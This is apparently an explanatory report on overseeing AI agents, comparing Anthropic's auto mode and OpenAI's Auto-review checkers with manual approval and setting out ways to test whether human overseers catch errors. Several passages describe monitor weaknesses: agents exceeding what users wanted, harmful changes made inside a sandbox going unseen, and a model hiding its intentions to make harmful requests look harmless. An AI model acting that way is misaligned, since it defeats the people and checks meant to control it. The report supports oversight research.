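OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works together with a technical sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. (It has nothing to do with the regulatory kind.) Codex can act freely inside the sandbox but needs permission to do anything outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

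| What happened | Of OpenAI's 10,000 actions | At the travel agency, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 | 1,856 |
| Went to the checking system | 720 | 144 |
| Blocked by the checking system | 7 | 1.4 |
| Reached a person | 3 | 0.6 |

If the agency's agent behaved the same way, the engineer would get about three questions a week instead of 144 a day, and few people would tire of reading three. But oversight would then depend almost entirely on the checking system.

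In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and caught six that auto mode missed, so adding a human decision to every automated one would have raised the total blocked to only 943. OpenAI's checker blocked 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

Real cases are harder. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had actually attempted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up old work may not mean the copies that colleagues still need. Anthropic wrote in March that replacing careful manual approval with the check was "arguably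 a regression". The August experiment shows that the check improves on what people in the testers' position do, which may be very different from careful manual approval.

Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is suggestive, but people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

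A checking system can also miss harmful actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that it evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so it does not catch harmful changes made inside the sandbox. A check can also misjudge what it does evaluate, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its check so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect the result. After the British firm Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

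Both companies also profit when customers let agents run for longer, which is a reason to want more independent tests. But the gap in Anthropic's experiment is so large that it is hard to argue that having a person click through every request is safer.

The engineer still has to decide what the agent may access and what it must never do, even if a user asks. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises customers to correct those limits first rather than teach the checker to approve the actions. The engineer must also settle questions of consent, since only the person who gave an instruction knows what they meant by it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams.

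Screening can also make the engineer's sample more useful. Suppose an AI system flags the most suspicious 5% of actions, and these include 80% of the bad ones. In the same 50 minutes, the engineer can read 70% of the flagged actions, which raises the chance of catching any given bad action from 3.5% to 56% (0.80 × 0.70). The engineer should still read a few actions at random, because otherwise nobody would see the 20% of bad actions that the system misses.

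### What deployers can choose

The travel agency has four basic options, and it can combine the first three.

| Option | Cost in speed | Cost in usefulness | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible actions | The agent waits at a few points, possibly overnight | Small, if few actions are irreversible | Reversible damage builds up; someone classifies an action wrongly |
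| Narrower permissions | Almost none for permitted work | Tasks that need forbidden access return to people | Harm within the permissions |
| Slower operation | Large | Urgent repairs wait | The engineer reads everything but tires |
| No deployment | All of the agent's speed | All of the agent's work | People's own mistakes |

Requiring approval for irreversible actions takes little time in software work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the travel agency's 2,000 actions would be irreversible, and the engineer could examine them properly in 80 minutes, at five minutes each. But Anthropic used an AI to make the estimate, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. If the agency's agent also wrote to customers and 10% of its actions were irreversible, reviewing them for five minutes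 each would again take 16.7 hours. An agent can also misjudge whether its actions are reversible, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy, so the agency should write the list of irreversible actions itself.

Narrower permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent has no access to the live database, it cannot delete bookings from it, even if the engineer approves every request unread. If about 93% of actions stayed inside the boundary, as at OpenAI, most work would continue as before. But an agent that cannot see live bookings may be unable to find a fault that occurs only there, and somebody must update the permissions whenever its job changes. According to Huxiu's summary, permissions that are too detailed cancel the gain in efficiency, while broad ones leave room for the agent to take unexpected routes.

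If the agency slowed the agent down until a person could read everything, it would lose 70% of the agent's output and most of an engineer's working day, since an engineer who reads for five hours a day can cover 600 actions. Holding the day's changes for one review before they go live is more practical. The agent keeps its pace, but a customer who cannot pay at ten in the morning may have to wait until evening for the repair.

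The productivity lost by interrupting an agent is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes with it. This figure probably overstates what the agency would lose by keeping manual approval, since the most enthusiastic users may have switched first.

Not using an agent is the right choice if a single undetected action could do unacceptable harm and restricting the agent's permissions enough to prevent that action would make the agent useless. This choice need not be permanent. AISI, for example, resumed most of its testing once it had tightened its controls.

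For the booking website, the travel agency should start with narrow permissions, because they cost little and work even when the engineer is tired. It can then require approval for any irreversible actions the permissions still allow and use an AI system to screen the rest. Anthropic urges lawmakers not to require human approval of every action. This position suits its business, but the evidence also supports it. Under such a rule, the agency's engineer would approve 2,000 actions a day and read very few of them.

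## Tests of whether an oversight arrangement works

An organisation that wants to show its oversight is more than a formality has to find out what its overseers catch, because a log of approvals is weak evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Laux and Ruschemeier derive a similar standard from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can oversee a system effectively. They argue that this requirement means nothing if nobody assesses whether the oversight measures work.

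Suppose an electricity supplier uses an AI agent to handle billing complaints. For each complaint, the agent proposes to refund the customer, refuse a refund, offer a payment plan or start a disconnection. Eight overseers each read 150 proposals a day, and approve or change them before the agent acts. In 20 working days they read 24,000 proposals. The supplier does not know that 2% of these are wrong.

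### What each measure can hide

The most direct test is for the supplier to insert errors on purpose and measure what share of them the overseers catch. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether they caught or missed each one. A high score can mean that the errors were too easy to spot. An overseer who objects to everything would also score 100%, so the supplier has to record false alarms as well. And if it inserts errors too often, the overseers will be more alert than on an ordinary day.

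The override rate is easier to collect, but a low one may mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independent their judgement was, but the figure alone cannot settle the matter. Checking whether the overrides were right helps less than one might expect, as two imaginary teams show:

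| Per 1,000 proposals | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that were right | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong proposals that the team approved | 4 | 84 |

Teams A and B each override 2% of proposals and are right in 80% of those cases. Team B misses most errors, but only a check of the approved proposals would reveal this. A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight works either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that a system that needs frequent intervention has a deficient design and should not be put into use until the risks have been dealt with.

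For faults that affect many customers at once, the supplier can measure the time from warning to stop. Suppose the agent also answers simple questions by itself, about ten a minute. In ten drills, the overseers stop it within one minute nine times and take two hours once. The average is about 13 minutes, but in the slowest drill the agent would have sent about 1,200 answers, so the supplier should report the slowest time too. The starting point also matters, because in AISI's July incident, timing from the alert would have left out the three days before it.

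Workload per overseer is the easiest figure to obtain. An overseer who reads 150 proposals in a seven-hour day has an average of 2.8 minutes for each. This average can hide uneven work, such as a morning of refunds that take 30 seconds each, followed by many disputed disconnections that need 15 minutes each. The EDPS checklist recommends setting a maximum quota per shift and giving overseers no other tasks at the same time. Overseers with a light workload may still not be paying attention.

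Finally, the supplier can switch the agent off for an afternoon and have the overseers decide complaints themselves. If each complaint takes 12 minutes by hand, eight people can finish 280 a day, less than a quarter of the usual number, so the drill also shows whether the supplier has a plan for the rest. Managers can make a drill look good by announcing it and bringing in extra staff. Even without these tricks, a drill shows only that people can do the work once they are told to take over, and they might still never notice on their own that they need to.

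### A test plan for the electricity supplier

The obvious way to find out what overseers miss is to recheck a sample of what they approved, but this yields few errors. If they catch 70% of the 480 wrong proposals in a month, they approve the other 144, which is about 0.6% of all approvals. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample of the logs as an example. Such a sample would contain only about 14 of those errors, and the supplier would have to reread more than 16,000 approvals to find 100. Inserted errors give a usable estimate with far less reading:

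1. Staff write 200 fictional complaints, each with a wrong proposal. They model them on real mistakes that came to light through appeals. Half involve disconnections, where a mistake does most harm.
2. A second expert confirms that a careful reader could spot each error from the file.
3. Software mixes the complaints into ordinary work at random over 20 working days, 25 per overseer. They belong to fictional accounts, so no customer suffers if somebody approves one.
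4. The overseers know that tests take place, but not when.
5. Before the test starts, the managers write down the hit rate they require and what they will do if the team falls short.
6. An experienced colleague rechecks a random sample of the overrides without knowing who made them.

The 200 complaints would raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to about 2.8%, which should not change the overseers' habits much. If *p* is the share of inserted errors that they catch and *n* the number inserted, the 95% margin of error is roughly

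1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Inserted errors | Margin if overseers catch 70% | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points | One overseer |
| 100 | ±9 points | Disconnections only |
| 200 | ±6 points | The whole team |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | The whole team after two months |

If the team catches 140 of the 200, its true hit rate is probably between 64% and 76%. Doubling the size of the test would narrow the margin of error by only about two points, so 200 is a reasonable number. The results are far too imprecise to rank individuals, since an overseer who catches 20 of 25 may be no better than one who catches 15. This is one reason to follow the EDPS's advice to look for a failure's causes, not a scapegoat.

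The margin applies only to these eight people. To predict how later recruits would do, the supplier has to allow for differences between overseers. If those differences account for 5% of the variation in the results, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 24 × 0.05), or about 1.5, to roughly nine points. Even a team that catches all 100 wrong disconnections, the most serious errors, could have a true miss rate of up to 3%.

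A good hit rate also does not prove that the overseers improve outcomes. Suppose the recheck of overrides suggests that the team made 1% of the correct proposals worse, about 235 in the month. The team also corrected 336 wrong ones. If both kinds of change matter equally, the work of eight people produced a net improvement of 101 cases out of 24,000. The supplier might do better to have them read only disconnections and refusals.

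Writing the test's fictional complaints at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours, and reading them another nine. A large supplier can manage that, but a small firm may not have the time or expertise to design the test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests starting with a checklist and adding experiments where its results are unclear. It does not specify how often to repeat the experiments, for instance after every update or change of staff. The EDPS checklist is firmer on updates, since a change in the system can make earlier training obsolete. The supplier should therefore run a new test for each new version of the model.

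Providers could spread the cost by building the test into their products. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a medical system might propose an unsuitable dose of insulin to test whether the doctor notices. It says the mode should work only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. That restriction makes sense for insulin and for agents that act without waiting for approval. But people who enter a test environment expect errors, so they are likely to catch a larger share of them there than at work. Where a person must approve each proposal, testing with fictional accounts during live work is safe enough and more realistic.

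### When there is no correct answer

Some of the supplier's decisions have no right answer to test against. Its policy allows a goodwill payment "where appropriate" to customers who waited months for a corrected bill, and reasonable people will disagree about who deserves one. Court judgments are an extreme case because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is through another.

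The supplier can still test whether the overseers think for themselves. It would give the same fictional files to two randomly chosen groups of overseers, with the agent recommending payment in one group's files and refusal in the other's. If the first group pays in 85% of cases and the second in 30%, the recommendation shifts decisions by 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points if each group decides 100 files. Some influence is legitimate, because a recommendation can contain useful information. But a shift close to 100 points would mean that the overseers almost always follow the agent. The same method can reveal discrimination if the two groups' files differ only in the customer's name.

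Another check is whether two overseers who see a file separately reach the same decision. The EDPS checklist recommends recording how often they agree, but raw agreement flatters them. If each pays in 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An agreement rate of 88% is then only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

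High agreement can also mean that both defer to the agent, so it is worth little without the experiment on recommendations.

Discretionary decisions still rest on facts. Overseers should notice if the agent refuses a payment because it misread the length of the wait, and the supplier can test this by inserting such errors, as before. Appeals help with the parts of a decision that depend on judgement. Crick uses controllability, authority and contestability to test whether human involvement has substance. If customers can contest a refusal before someone new, they get a second judgement, even though neither judgement can be proved correct.

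The supplier should choose the criteria for any check in advance. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one afterwards.

### European standards on oversight

The EU has no finished standard for how the supplier or its provider should run such tests. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, took exceptional measures to have the delayed AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. One standard, EN 18286, is complete, but it covers quality management rather than oversight. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the *Official Journal* had published its reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

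The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, which partly addresses Laux and Ruschemeier's concern that providers will just display a warning. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload, and cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will probably help the agent's provider more than the supplier. A parallel international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. Its comment period ended in February (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025).

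Who drafts these clauses matters, because a weak test for automation bias would let weak oversight pass. In November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the drafting process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Until the standard is ready, the EDPS checklist is the most practical official substitute. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS stresses that it does not establish legal compliance. A company can use most of it, but ticking "error detection rate" shows only that someone measures the rate, not that the rate is good.

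### Audits and rulings on nominal review

Article 14 does not apply yet, so the clearest ruling on nominal review comes from data protection law. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions under the GDPR. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, also treats a decision without meaningful human intervention as one based solely on automated processing. Results like those of the test plan could therefore be used in court as evidence for or against the electricity supplier.

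Testing only whether overseers can spot errors would have missed the causes of two failures that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

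An auditor can learn more from what happens to people who object than from override rates. The auditor can trace the last 20 overrides to see whether a manager reversed them and whether the overseers' bonuses or appraisals suffered. Override rates alone might have led an auditor to blame the advisers in Poland and the clerks in Australia.

### What to do if overseers fail the test

Suppose the supplier's team catches only 30% of the inserted errors, and better training and a lighter workload do not help. Green's (2021) proposal for "institutional oversight" of government algorithms would call for finding this out before the agent handled its first complaint. Under the proposal, an agency's form of human oversight counts as ineffective until evidence shows that it works. The agency also needs democratic approval, after a public review, before it can adopt the system.

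An agency can't observe oversight of real work before that work begins, and evidence from one office may not hold in another. In a trial, the agent could make proposals while staff decide without seeing them. This would show how often the agent errs, but not how staff behave after six months of approving its proposals. Democratic approval is also weak protection for unpopular groups, such as the welfare recipients affected by Robodebt. The evidence requirement is the stronger half of Green's proposal, and a regulator could also apply it to private firms.

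Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026). British regulators already have a way to apply this view, because they can fine or ban the named senior managers who are personally accountable for parts of a bank's business. An accountable manager at the electricity supplier would have a reason to replace a failing team with something better, such as spending limits or automated checks, rather than keep it for show.

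Accountability usually takes effect after the harm. A fine does not restore heating to a family that an AI agent wrongly disconnected in January. Accountability also depends on measurement, since a manager who never tests the agent's decisions may not learn of the errors they are supposed to answer for. It therefore suits frequent mistakes that the company can find and compensate customers for, if the manager must publish or report the test results.

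The remaining option is to ban the use. The EDPS checklist supports a temporary ban for systems that need frequent intervention, and the British parliamentary committee wants a permanent one for very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm. Of the three options, only a ban prevents all of the agent's errors. But people would then make the decisions, and they may do worse. If staff working alone decided 4% of complaints wrongly, they would make 960 mistakes in a month of 24,000 complaints, twice as many as the agent would make without oversight. Failing the test shows that the overseers add little, but it doesn't show whether the agent is worse than the staff who would replace it.

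The supplier can oversee different agent tasks differently. Wrong refunds are cheap to correct, so it could drop the ineffective review of refunds, put a named manager in charge of them and recheck samples. Disconnections can endanger people within hours, so the agent should not propose them until the overseers have shown in a new test that they catch the errors.
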